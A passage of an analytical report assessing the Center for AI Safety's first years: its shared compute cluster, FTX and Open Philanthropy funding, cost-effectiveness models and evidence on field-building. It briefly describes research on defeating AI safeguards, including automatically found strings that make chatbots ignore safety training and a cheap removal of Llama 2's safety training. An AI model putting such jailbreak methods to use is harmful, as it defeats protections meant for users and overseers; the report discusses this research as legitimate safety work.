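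The cluster had 256 chips for 63 projects, or about four each if divided equally, which is what the typical academic already had. Users gained mainly because they didn't all need the cluster at once, so one project could take 32 chips for a weekend while others waited or wrote up their results. The chips also had more memory and faster connections than most people could get on campus.

Sharing the cluster caused storage problems. One user unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of artificial data, and several others stored separate copies of the same datasets. Meanwhile, 70% of the fast storage inside the machines was idle. CAIS introduced storage limits and bought software to use the idle space. WEKA credits that software with letting the cluster grow from an average of 30 researchers to more than 200. The second figure is close to the total number CAIS had admitted by late 2023, so fewer people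 were probably active at any one time.

The April 2023 paper, *DiverseVul*, came from a group that included the Berkeley security researcher David Wagner. The group collected almost 19,000 functions, or sections of computer code, with known security flaws and about 330,000 without, then tested how well 11 kinds of model could tell them apart. Language models did better than models designed around the structure of code, but all of them raised too many false alarms to be of much practical use. The project falls under systemic safety because the 2021 agenda had asked for tools that find and repair insecure code.

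In a better-known paper that September, Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues found that a language model that has learned "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". They fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as the name of a made-up composer, and the models couldn't name the person when given the composition. GPT-4 had the same trouble with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Knowing about this "reversal curse" helps researchers understand what a model has learned, though its connection to preventing a catastrophe is fairly distant.

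The center's list of supported academics includes professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and the Korean university KAIST. Its list of 109 papers includes MACHIAVELLI and other work by Hendrycks and his staff, so some of the papers reflect CAIS's own use of the cluster rather than its support for outside researchers.

A preference for professors probably also favoured universities that already did a lot of research. The same thing happened on computers that the American government paid for, where researchers at the country's most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users between 2014 and 2023, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

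CAIS has closed the general application form for its compute cluster and now limits new outside access to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences.

The Center for AI Safety's *Work overview* still advertised free access to the cluster in November 2026. But according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, the computing power behind notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months. If that pace held from the cluster's opening until November 2026, that power grew about 500-fold, and CAIS would have needed some 130,000 A100s to keep its original position relative to those models.

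### The Berkeley alternative

CAIS was not the first to build a cluster for academic safety research. In March 2022, a month before CAIS formed, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,443,540 over three years for the organisation Hofvarpnir Studios, according to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* (2022). Hofvarpnir was to create and maintain a cluster for the Berkeley lab of Jacob Steinhardt, one of Hendrycks's doctoral advisers, and for researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence.

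This arrangement was simpler. The funder already knew and trusted the main user, so nobody had to judge applications from dozens of professors. Steinhardt's students could also count on having the machines for three years. But the money didn't help a professor in Tübingen or Seoul who wanted to try a safety project. CAIS's version suited its aim of reaching the wider ML community much better, although CAIS had to choose between applicants and support people whose needs it didn't know in advance.

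In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,587,634 over three years so that Steinhardt's lab could buy its own computing power through the university, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025). That is about $860,000 a year, compared with $480,000 for Hofvarpnir. A large lab evidently still needed its own supply, even with free access to a shared cluster.

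### Could it speed up AI as well?

Chips are as useful for making models more capable as for making them safer. Hendrycks had warned about such capabilities externalities, and by running a cluster, CAIS took on some responsibility for those created by the researchers who used it.

The cluster would have needed 20 years to train a rival to GPT-4, so nobody was going to build one on it. The danger was that someone would use it to discover something that larger developers could apply. The reversal curse, a weakness in language models that Berglund and his colleagues identified, is a good example. In 2024 researchers at Meta showed that training a model on text in both directions largely fixed the problem, and that with the same amount of data their models also did better on standard tasks.

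Some of the other supported work is hard to reconcile with CAIS's own rule. The center's list includes the team behind VisualWebArena, a benchmark from early 2024 that tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks on realistic websites. Agents score higher when they are better at using the web, a general skill with commercial value. But safety researchers need to know what agents can do, and some of the team later used the benchmark's websites to study attacks on agents.

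The ML safety course taught applicants about side effects on capabilities, but in its published description of eligible work, CAIS did not ask them to measure these effects. Asking would have been awkward because CAIS was trying to attract professors. Such a request might also have been hard to enforce, since CAIS's 2024 study *Safetywashing* found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability.

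A lab that moves its safety experiments to a free cluster also has more of its own chips for other work. A grant would have the same effect, though, and the amounts were tiny compared with what companies were spending. The cluster probably did little to speed up AI overall, and what it did came from a few papers.

### Would they have done the work anyway?

CAIS asked users how much the cluster had helped. Of the labs that replied, 70% said their project would not have been possible "in its current scope", and the other 30% said the cluster had significantly accelerated their research. CAIS didn't report how many labs replied, and the labs had good reason to speak well of a free service. Even if their replies were accurate, they don't show whether the 70% would have done a smaller version of the same project without the cluster.

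Some of the researchers probably would have done their work without the cluster. *DiverseVul* also acknowledges support from the National Science Foundation and two other sources, and its models were far smaller than GPT-3. Another group on the center's list removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 on a budget of a few hundred dollars.

People in the safety community had already discussed cheaper options. In *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, someone proposed a shared cluster for academic and independent researchers, but wasn't sure how many needed one. A commenter advised against running a cluster. Google already let researchers use its AI chips for free, but they had to pay for the storage and ordinary computers that went with them. The commenter wrote that many couldn't afford even $500 a month for this, and so went without chips worth more than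 $50,000 a month. A charity could pay those bills instead of running a cluster.

On those figures, each dollar would have given researchers access to a hundred dollars' worth of computing, which CAIS could hardly match by renting chips from Oracle. The proposer worried that Google might end the scheme at any time. The commenter replied that researchers would then be no worse off than before, and that a cluster would become outdated in the meantime. But Google's chips required different software from the Nvidia chips most academics used, and paying researchers' bills would not have given them an engineer to call when a job crashed.

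The cluster therefore made the most difference to researchers who wanted to retrain or study the internals of large open models but had neither the hardware nor the staff. It more likely let a well-funded lab at Berkeley or Stanford run a bigger experiment or wait less time.

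## Who paid for the first year?

Nearly all of CAIS's early money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt seven months after CAIS formed, and from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2022 | FTX | At least $6,500,000 | Only partly known |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,160,000 | General support |
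| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,433,000 | Philosophy Fellowship, a workshop, NeurIPS prizes |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,866,559 | General support, as an "exit grant" |

The FTX figure comes from a court filing by the exchange's bankruptcy lawyers, which Bloomberg Law covered in *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Open Philanthropy reported the other amounts. Its dates are award dates, which may differ from payment dates.

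### FTX and its Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. In February 2022 FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023).

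*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million after four months, including about $20 million for AI. (The second name is Leopold Aschenbrenner's forum username.) Some of the money went through regrantors, more than 100 people who each had between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away. The fund's staff presumed that a regrantor's choice was good, checked it mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave away and how well they chose.

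Three of these regrants were for projects that CAIS ran or supported. The fund promised up to $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, $50,000 for prizes in the Trojan Detection Challenge and $30,000 for the robustness prizes at ECCV. ML Safety Scholars needed the money quickly because Woodside and his colleagues had planned the summer course in a hurry, and few government agencies could have approved a grant in time.

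Those three grants add up to $570,000, less than a tenth of what FTX's lawyers said it gave CAIS. The other $5.9 million or so is harder to trace because Beckstead and colleagues listed only examples. They were also writing in June, and FTX was still sending CAIS money in September.

### What the collapse stopped

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The Future Fund's staff resigned on the day of the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. ABI noted that some university researchers were left without promised money, while others tried to pay back grants before a court could order them to.

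CAIS had finished ML Safety Scholars by then. Its clearest loss was the SafeBench contest, whose prize money was expected to come from the Future Fund.

Open Philanthropy awarded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) $5,160,000 in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. It had also invited people who had lost FTX funding to apply for help, but its description of the CAIS grant doesn't mention FTX. It may already have been planning the grant before the collapse.

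The February award looks more like a replacement for lost money, though there is little evidence for this. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $1,433,000 for the Philosophy Fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness, and "prizes for safety-related competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference". The fellowship was presumably the largest of the three, since stipends for its twelve fellows would come to $720,000, about half of the grant.

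That conference had ended two months earlier, and the Future Fund had promised prize money for a contest there. So Open Philanthropy may have been paying prizes that FTX had left unpaid, though it did not call the grant a rescue. It could equally have agreed to pay for the prizes in 2022 and finished the paperwork late.

### Whose money was in the 2022 accounts?

CAIS reported $6,658,500 in contributions on its tax return for 2022. FTX's $6.5 million and Open Philanthropy's November grant total $11.66 million, so most of one of them must be missing from the return.

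CAIS did not name its donors in its published figures, and two different sets of grants happen to come close to the total. FTX's money would leave $158,500 to come from other donors, while Open Philanthropy's November and February grants together would leave $65,500.

The balance sheet, which Intellispect reproduces, points strongly to FTX. CAIS held $5,896,229 in cash at the end of the year:

| Item | Amount |
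|---|---|
| Revenue | $6,660,060 |
| Minus expenses | −$816,760 |
| Plus bills not yet paid | +$100,114 |
| Minus costs paid in advance | −$47,185 |
| Cash at the end of 2022 | $5,896,229 |

The sum is exact, so the accounts don't include another $5 million or $6 million that arrived in 2022 but wasn't counted as revenue. If the revenue had come from Open Philanthropy, the FTX money would have to appear elsewhere in the accounts, perhaps as a debt that CAIS expected to repay. But CAIS reported total liabilities of only $100,114. FTX had made its payments by September, whereas Open Philanthropy could easily have awarded a grant in November and paid it in January.

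CAIS also seems to have treated all of that year's contributions as restricted, meaning that donors had limited what CAIS could spend the money on or when. This fits grants for particular projects somewhat better than general support, although general support can come with a time limit.

Charities normally count a firm promise as revenue when the donor makes it, and list any unpaid part as a grant receivable. CAIS listed no grants receivable, so either Open Philanthropy's November award was not yet a firm promise or CAIS didn't record it in the usual way. Some of FTX's money may have reached CAIS through another organisation without appearing in CAIS's own revenue.

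The donors' tax returns don't show whether the $5.16 million was paid in 2022 or 2023. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile compiled from such returns, lists it under 2023, which would fit a payment after New Year. But Good Ventures Foundation pays for most of what Open Philanthropy recommends, and its *Return of Private Foundation* covers July 2022 to June 2023. A payment in December 2022 would fall in the same tax year as one in April 2023.

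If this reading is right, FTX supplied about 98% of CAIS's contributions in 2022. CAIS spent much less than it received that year. Its expenses were $816,760, about half of them for staff. In the return, CAIS listed more than 140 papers and hundreds of attendees at its NeurIPS workshop among its results.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) depended much less on FTX by the spring of 2023. In April, Open Philanthropy gave it another $4,025,729 for general support, which CAIS could spend as it chose. FTX then accounted for 38% of the money the two donors had given or awarded since May 2022.

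But CAIS could not be sure of keeping the FTX money. At the end of 2022, its assets exceeded its debts by $5,843,300. Repaying $6.5 million that day would have left it about $657,000 short. Open Philanthropy's grants made CAIS much more likely to survive such a repayment.

### The attempt to get the money back

When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its lawyers can try to recover gifts it made in the previous two years. If the company was already insolvent when it made a gift, the recipient may have to return it even if they did nothing wrong, because the company was in effect giving away money it owed to its creditors. FTX made all its payments to CAIS within about six months of its bankruptcy.

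FTX's new managers pursued many recipients of the company's money. Stanford University said in September 2023 that it would return its gifts from FTX "in their entirety" (Pollard and Randles, 2023). The following month, FTX asked the court for permission to examine the records of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism (Keely, 2023).

On 25 October, two days after that report, FTX asked the court for a subpoena that would order CAIS to hand over documents and information about the payments and any contracts behind them. FTX had not yet made a claim for the money.

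In the filing, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), FTX said that CAIS had "rejected the Debtors' requests to voluntarily provide an accounting". By FTX's account, the two sides spoke by telephone on 22 August and exchanged emails in early October without agreeing, and CAIS did not reply to a formal request that FTX sent on 10 October. PYMNTS asked CAIS for comment but had not heard back when it published, and CAIS doesn't appear to have given its reasons in public.

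Neither CAIS nor FTX appears to have announced how their dispute ended. CAIS may have paid back some or all of the money in a private settlement, as other charities did. An independent examiner reported to the court in 2024 that FTX had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. Or FTX may have dropped the matter. Its general deadline to sue grantees in the bankruptcy court passed in November 2024, though a grantee could have agreed to extend it.

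### The exit grant

In October 2023, the month of the subpoena request, Open Philanthropy awarded CAIS $1,866,559, which it described as an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations. An exit grant is normally a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other donors.

Open Philanthropy gave no reason for ending its support, and no published evidence favours any one explanation. Possible reasons include the FTX dispute, CAIS's turn towards public advocacy after its statement on extinction, and CAIS's new fame, which might have made other donors easier to find. Open Philanthropy also used the same label for a $423,500 grant to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank it had paid to work on AI safety policy.

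### Too few donors?

FTX and Open Philanthropy were separate organisations, but both drew on effective altruism for their priorities. Nick Beckstead had worked at Open Philanthropy before he ran the Future Fund. Bankman-Fried provided most of the Future Fund's money, and Open Philanthropy's came largely from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of existing AI systems, criticised this sort of funding in WIRED a few weeks after FTX collapsed. She argued that research follows money, and that rich supporters of effective altruism had pulled the field towards speculative future dangers and away from people AI was already harming. CAIS was certainly using money to try to change what researchers worked on. In 2022, a student could win a workshop prize for connecting a paper to human extinction, but the same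 workshop offered no comparable sum for connecting it to, say, unfair lending decisions.

The Future Fund had tried to spread its decisions more widely. Beckstead and colleagues hoped that regrantors would notice things the staff had missed and bring in a wider range of viewpoints, but they chose them partly from "people who share our values", which limited that range. They also invited applications from anyone, received more than 1,700 and funded 69. They had hoped the open call would attract capable founders from outside their usual circles, and were disappointed by how few it brought in.

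Defenders of these donors can also say that hardly anyone else was paying for the work. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems in early 2023, but Open Philanthropy helped fund that too. If FTX and Open Philanthropy had stayed away for fear of having too much influence, there would probably have been less safety research in 2022, rather than the same amount with more varied backers. This is a good defence of their decision to give money, but a weaker one of how they chose what to fund, because a donor with no rivals has more reason than usual to seek out people who disagree with it.

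CAIS allowed some room for disagreement. Open Philanthropy's February grant supported the Philosophy Fellowship and, through it, Gallow's criticism of a famous argument for expecting an AI catastrophe. But Gallow was disputing the strength of the case for expecting a catastrophe, within a programme about that kind of risk, while Gebru's complaint was about which risks got a programme at all.

CAIS later had more donors and smaller grants. For 2024, Grantable lists eight funders that gave about $2.3 million in total, compared with $10.7 million in 2023, 86% of it from Good Ventures. The list is incomplete. It has no payment that matches the exit grant, and it omits $909,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, that appears in Cause IQ's profile of CAIS. The largest funder for 2024, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, distributes other people's money, so its $1,050,540 may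 have come from a donor CAIS already had. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 for safety research. That grant made CAIS a little less dependent on effective altruists, but CAIS was now taking money from a developer whose models it tested.

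## Did more researchers take up safety work because of it?

CAIS probably led some researchers to take up safety work, but nobody collected the evidence that would show how many. In October 2022 it hoped that most ML researchers would learn the case for worrying about AI and that a significant proportion would work on safety. By mid-2023 it could count course graduates, contest entries, newsletter subscribers and cluster users, but to measure its effect it would also have needed to know what the same people would have done without it. For example, a doctoral student who was going to study Trojans anyway and entered the contest for the prize money would be counted as an entrant, even though CAIS had not brought a new researcher into the field.

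In July 2023, CAIS published two cost-effectiveness models on the Effective Altruism Forum to estimate the difference it had made. One covered student programmes and the other covered professional programmes.

### Counting in research years

The unit was the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by an ML research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. For one person over 60 years, the total is

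QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) · *r*(*t*) · *p*(*t*) · *d*(*t*) · *q*(*t*) d*t*

Here *s* is a weight for the person's job and *a* is their ability. The integral contains the time they spend on research (*h*), the relevance of their topic (*r*), their productivity compared with its peak (*p*), a discount for later work (*d*) and the chance that they are still in AI (*q*). A programme's benefit is its participants' total with the programme minus their total without it.

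*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) explains the weights, which vary widely. An hour of a professor's time counts as much as ten hours of a research scientist's or a hundred of a doctoral student's. Work on Trojans counts ten times as much as work on adversarial robustness, and work on making AI systems averse to power counts a hundred times as much. Topics that CAIS thought had little to do with safety have a weight of zero or close to it.

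Research also loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. CAIS reasoned that a new research area tends to grow exponentially, so people who join early have far more influence over it.

Suppose 100 scientists come to an event, and one of them moves from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. The event would be worth 60 QARYs without the discount, but only 1 ÷ (−ln 0.8), or about 4.5, with it. The discount reduces the value of undergraduate courses most. If a student starts doing research eight years from now, that first year counts for only 17% of a year of research today.

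These were the main results, with two ways of simply paying someone to do research for comparison:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
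| Pay a doctoral student to study Trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Pay a scientist to study Trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The scientist in the last row scores so highly because CAIS assumed they were ten times as able as the average ML researcher and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two gives 100 QARYs, and small deductions for timing and productivity reduce that to 84.

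ML Safety Scholars did worse than either comparison. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* attributes this mainly to how little the course changed the relevance of what its students would go on to study. That is plausible, since 90% of the graduates had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety before the course.

### Two people at a social

The social has by far the best score for its cost. *ML Safety NeurIPS Social* (Krueger, Lummis and Clymer, 2022) advertised it as a "semi-structured social meetup" for people interested in safety. The event cost about $15 a head, which implies roughly 350 people, and CAIS counted anyone who stayed longer than five minutes. Its 150 QARYs work out to about 0.43 per person, or five months of an average scientist's work on adversarial robustness.

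That result, which seems large for five minutes, comes from a very small assumed change. CAIS thought the social raised the average relevance of attendees' later research by roughly 0.05, on a scale where adversarial robustness scores 1 and Trojans score 10. The average would rise by that much if one attendee in 200, or fewer than two of the 350, moved from an irrelevant topic to Trojans. Professors also made up a large share of the attendees, and their heavy weighting accounts for much of the rest of the result.

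A gathering of 350 researchers could plausibly have led two of them to change topic, and just as plausibly none. No headcount could show which happened.

For the Trojan contest, CAIS assumed that the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered already spent half their research time on Trojans. The other half went to topics with a relevance of 0.1, so the average relevance of their research was 5.05. CAIS assumed they would redirect 2% of their research to Trojans after the contest. Half of that 2% would have gone to Trojans anyway, so the average rises only to 5.15. CAIS expected no change in the research of the engineers who entered.

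The tables give averages without ranges, but CAIS did test its assumptions. It found that switching between two plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's estimated benefit more than a thousandfold. For instance, someone who shares Larsen's doubts about Trojans might rate them no higher than adversarial robustness, which would cut the scores of the contest and both comparisons about tenfold.

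The NeurIPS workshop is a better test, because its benefit comes almost entirely from what people did later. CAIS offered a reason to expect some change, which was that it had paid researchers to write about existential risk in their papers. But people who submit to a safety workshop are often interested in safety already. Suppose that nine-tenths of the change CAIS credited to the workshop would have happened without it:

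360 × 0.1 = 36 QARYs, and 36 ÷ $0.11 million ≈ 330 per $1 million

If its estimated cost-effectiveness were cut tenfold, the workshop would still be about twice as cost-effective as paying the talented scientist. It would become less cost-effective than paying the scientist if about 95% of the change would have happened anyway. The same tenfold cut would leave ML Safety Scholars, which was already well behind, at 1.9 QARYs per $1 million.

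So events for working researchers look better than the summer course under a fairly wide range of assumptions, and CAIS did drop the course. The models are much weaker evidence that any of the programmes had an effect, because CAIS staff estimated the effect themselves and entered it into the models. They asked people who ran such programmes how participants' research might have changed, then adjusted the answers. CAIS called most of its assumptions "first-pass guesses", and wrote that this was not a robust way to estimate something so important. It recommended comparing participants' publications before and after a programme with those of a control group, but does not seem to have published such a comparison.

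Even a perfect version would have covered only part of what CAIS was doing by then, because persuading a minister or a voter doesn't count toward QARYs.

### What researchers thought

Surveys offer some evidence on the first half of CAIS's goal, that researchers should know the argument. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 738 machine learning experts in 2022, repeating a survey from 2016 (Stewart and Grace, 2022). It ran the survey again in autumn 2023. One question was whether society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did.

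| Survey | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 49% |
| Summer 2022 | 69% |
| Autumn 2023 | 70% |

The big increase came too early for CAIS to have caused it. When the second survey closed in 2022, CAIS was about four months old and its introductory course was only just going online. Nearly everything CAIS did in its first year happened between the second and third surveys, when the figure rose by one point. The third survey covered more conferences, so its respondents are not quite comparable to those in the second, and many researchers did not respond to any of the three surveys. Still, such a small rise is evidence against the claim that CAIS won over the ML community in its first year.

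The 69% figure is also hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Woodside's view, from the same year, that "safety" was a toxic word in machine learning. Researchers may have held back less because they disliked the subject than because they had no particular reason to work on it themselves.

### What researchers did

There is less evidence on the second half of the goal, the work itself. The natural test would be to repeat Hendrycks's count of safety papers at NeurIPS and see how far the share had moved from 2% towards a third. He doesn't appear to have published a second count, and one would be hard to interpret. After 2022 a great many researchers began to study why chatbots make things up and how users get round their restrictions, and a second count could include all of that work as safety or almost none of it.

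"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" has hundreds of citations, but researchers may cite it either because it gave them an idea or only as background in an introduction.

Figures on jobs are a little better. *Field Building Analysis*, which draws on a 2025 study of the field's growth, reports that the number of people in technical safety work has grown by about 21% a year since 2020. But the growth started before CAIS existed, and an average can't show whether it sped up in 2022 or 2023. A count of full-time jobs also measures progress towards CAIS's goals less well than it does for other organisations, since it could easily miss a professor who has started spending a fifth of her time on robustness.

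The best sign that the strategy could work came just after CAIS's first year. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, some of them at CAIS, published an automatic method for finding strings of text that make chatbots ignore their safety training. Strings found using open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Bard. Researchers had been generating attacks on smaller language models automatically since at least 2019, so CAIS exaggerated when it later wrote that this work had created the field of automatic attacks on large language models. But many groups did take up the problem and try to beat the paper's scores, much as Hendrycks had hoped.

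A study of GPT-4's trustworthiness that CAIS lists among its 2023 research won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS that year. But the award went to researchers who were already working on safety, and it doesn't show how many others took up safety work.

### The names on the statement

The statement of 30 May 2023 looks like stronger evidence. Dozens of computer science professors signed a sentence about extinction, less than two years after Hendrycks had left it implicit in his agenda. Had CAIS's programmes persuaded them?

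A few signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* have clear links to CAIS. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt had helped write the 2021 agenda, and Dawn Song had co-supervised Hendrycks's doctorate with Steinhardt. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, co-hosted the NeurIPS social. Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was on the panel at the NeurIPS workshop, according to SlidesLive's *Panel Discussion* (2022).

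None of the speakers seems to have taken up safety work because of the Center. Schulman, Steinhardt and Song had influenced Hendrycks's thinking at least as much as he had influenced theirs. Krueger had co-written a research agenda on human survival with Andrew Critch in 2020. Li might be a partial exception, but organisers usually invite speakers who already care about the subject.

CAIS said little about how it gathered the signatures. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that it verified signatories by email or personal contact, but not who first approached them or what they had read. Contacts from the previous year may well have helped, since a professor is more likely to answer an email from someone who has given her free time on a computing cluster. But nobody has published a comparison of the signatories with the people who used CAIS's programmes. Most students on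 its courses wouldn't have been among the prominent signatories anyway.

Signing also committed people to very little. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the one-sentence statement did not specify what the risks were, how severe they were or what anyone should do about them. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed, soon wrote on his blog that he had been thinking about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had paid too little attention to the word "extinction".

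The statement shows that by May 2023 a respected ML researcher could talk about extinction without much damage to their reputation. It can't show when this became true, because nobody had organised a similar statement in 2021.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine days before the virtual workshops at NeurIPS. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Anyone who became interested in safety that winter had probably used at least one, whether or not they had heard of CAIS.

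The most famous signatories said that progress in AI had changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and told reporters that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. Yoshua Bengio has given a similar account of his reaction to ChatGPT. For these two, progress in AI is clearly a better explanation than the Center's work.

This explanation is less convincing for ordinary researchers. Between AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023, respondents' combined forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT and its successors are the obvious candidates for what caused the shift. Yet the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5% both times, and the share who wanted more safety research hardly changed. If ChatGPT drew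 many ML researchers into safety, it may have done so mainly by giving them something new to study and giving companies a reason to hire them.

That would have made CAIS's work more useful, since newcomers need problems, courses and computing power. The chatbot attacks of July 2023 depended on both a method that others could measure and improve and popular chatbots worth attacking, so it makes little sense to divide credit for the resulting research between the two.

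### A missing comparison group

Like CAIS, many AI safety programmes have failed to measure their effect. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) looked at 17 programmes that train people for AI safety careers and found that none had published a comparison group. Only two had given the response rate for the survey behind their main claims. The 17 did not include CAIS's programmes, but they did include MATS, whose first round Zhang had helped run.

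Thomas-Walters was particularly struck that 30% of respondents to MATS's alumni survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field anyway, so a high employment rate could mean only that MATS is good at choosing applicants. The same doubt applies to Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which traced more than 600 people from nine fellowships and found about 80% still working in AI safety.

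By contrast, the stipend for ML Safety Scholars seems to have attracted students who would otherwise have stayed away, but spending a summer on safety is a smaller commitment than making a career of it.

Thomas-Walters also raised the problem that a graduate who gets a safety job may have taken it from someone equally good. This matters less for CAIS's main audience, because a professor who switches from image recognition to anomaly detection keeps her post, so the safety field gains a researcher.

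AI Safety Camp, a programme that puts newcomers into small teams to work on a project, did commission an outside assessment. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that 5–10% of participants became safety researchers because of the camp. If the camp made no difference to the careers of those who didn't answer the assessment's survey, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

Applying those rates to the 104 students who finished or dropped out of ML Safety Scholars gives a rough check on CAIS's model. At 5–10%, the program would have produced five to ten additional researchers, at $33,000 to $63,000 each. At 1.6%, it would have produced one or two, at about $200,000 each. The true rate could be even lower, since many of the students were learning machine learning from scratch.

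Some funders are more confident. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), cites surveys and conversations suggesting that earlier programmes had large effects on people who now work on AI safety. These accounts are some evidence, because people often know what got them started. But surveys of people who stayed in the field leave out those who took a course and then did something else, and the grantmaker's own team funds this kind of programme.

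Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed, which would give better evidence and take little work. Programmes already have the scores, and jobs and publications are mostly public. CAIS could still try this with the summer of 2022. It turned down well over 300 applicants to ML Safety Scholars, and most of those students will have graduated by now. CAIS would need their consent or another lawful basis for using their data.

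Even then the answer might be imprecise. Suppose 9 of the 60 weakest students the course admitted now work in safety, as do 5 of the 60 strongest it rejected. The difference would be about 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to 18, so the course might have done a lot of good or none. Thomas-Walters therefore suggested that programmes pool their results.

Someone who had rated hundreds of applicants for another training programme raised a different objection, that a study of borderline applicants would not measure the effect on the best participants. They ran their programme mostly for the top three, who they thought often achieved more than the other twelve combined. Hendrycks and Woodside had found citations in machine learning to be just as lopsided. If safety research works the same way, CAIS's effect on the field could depend on a handful of people, and asking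 them would be the most direct way to look for it.
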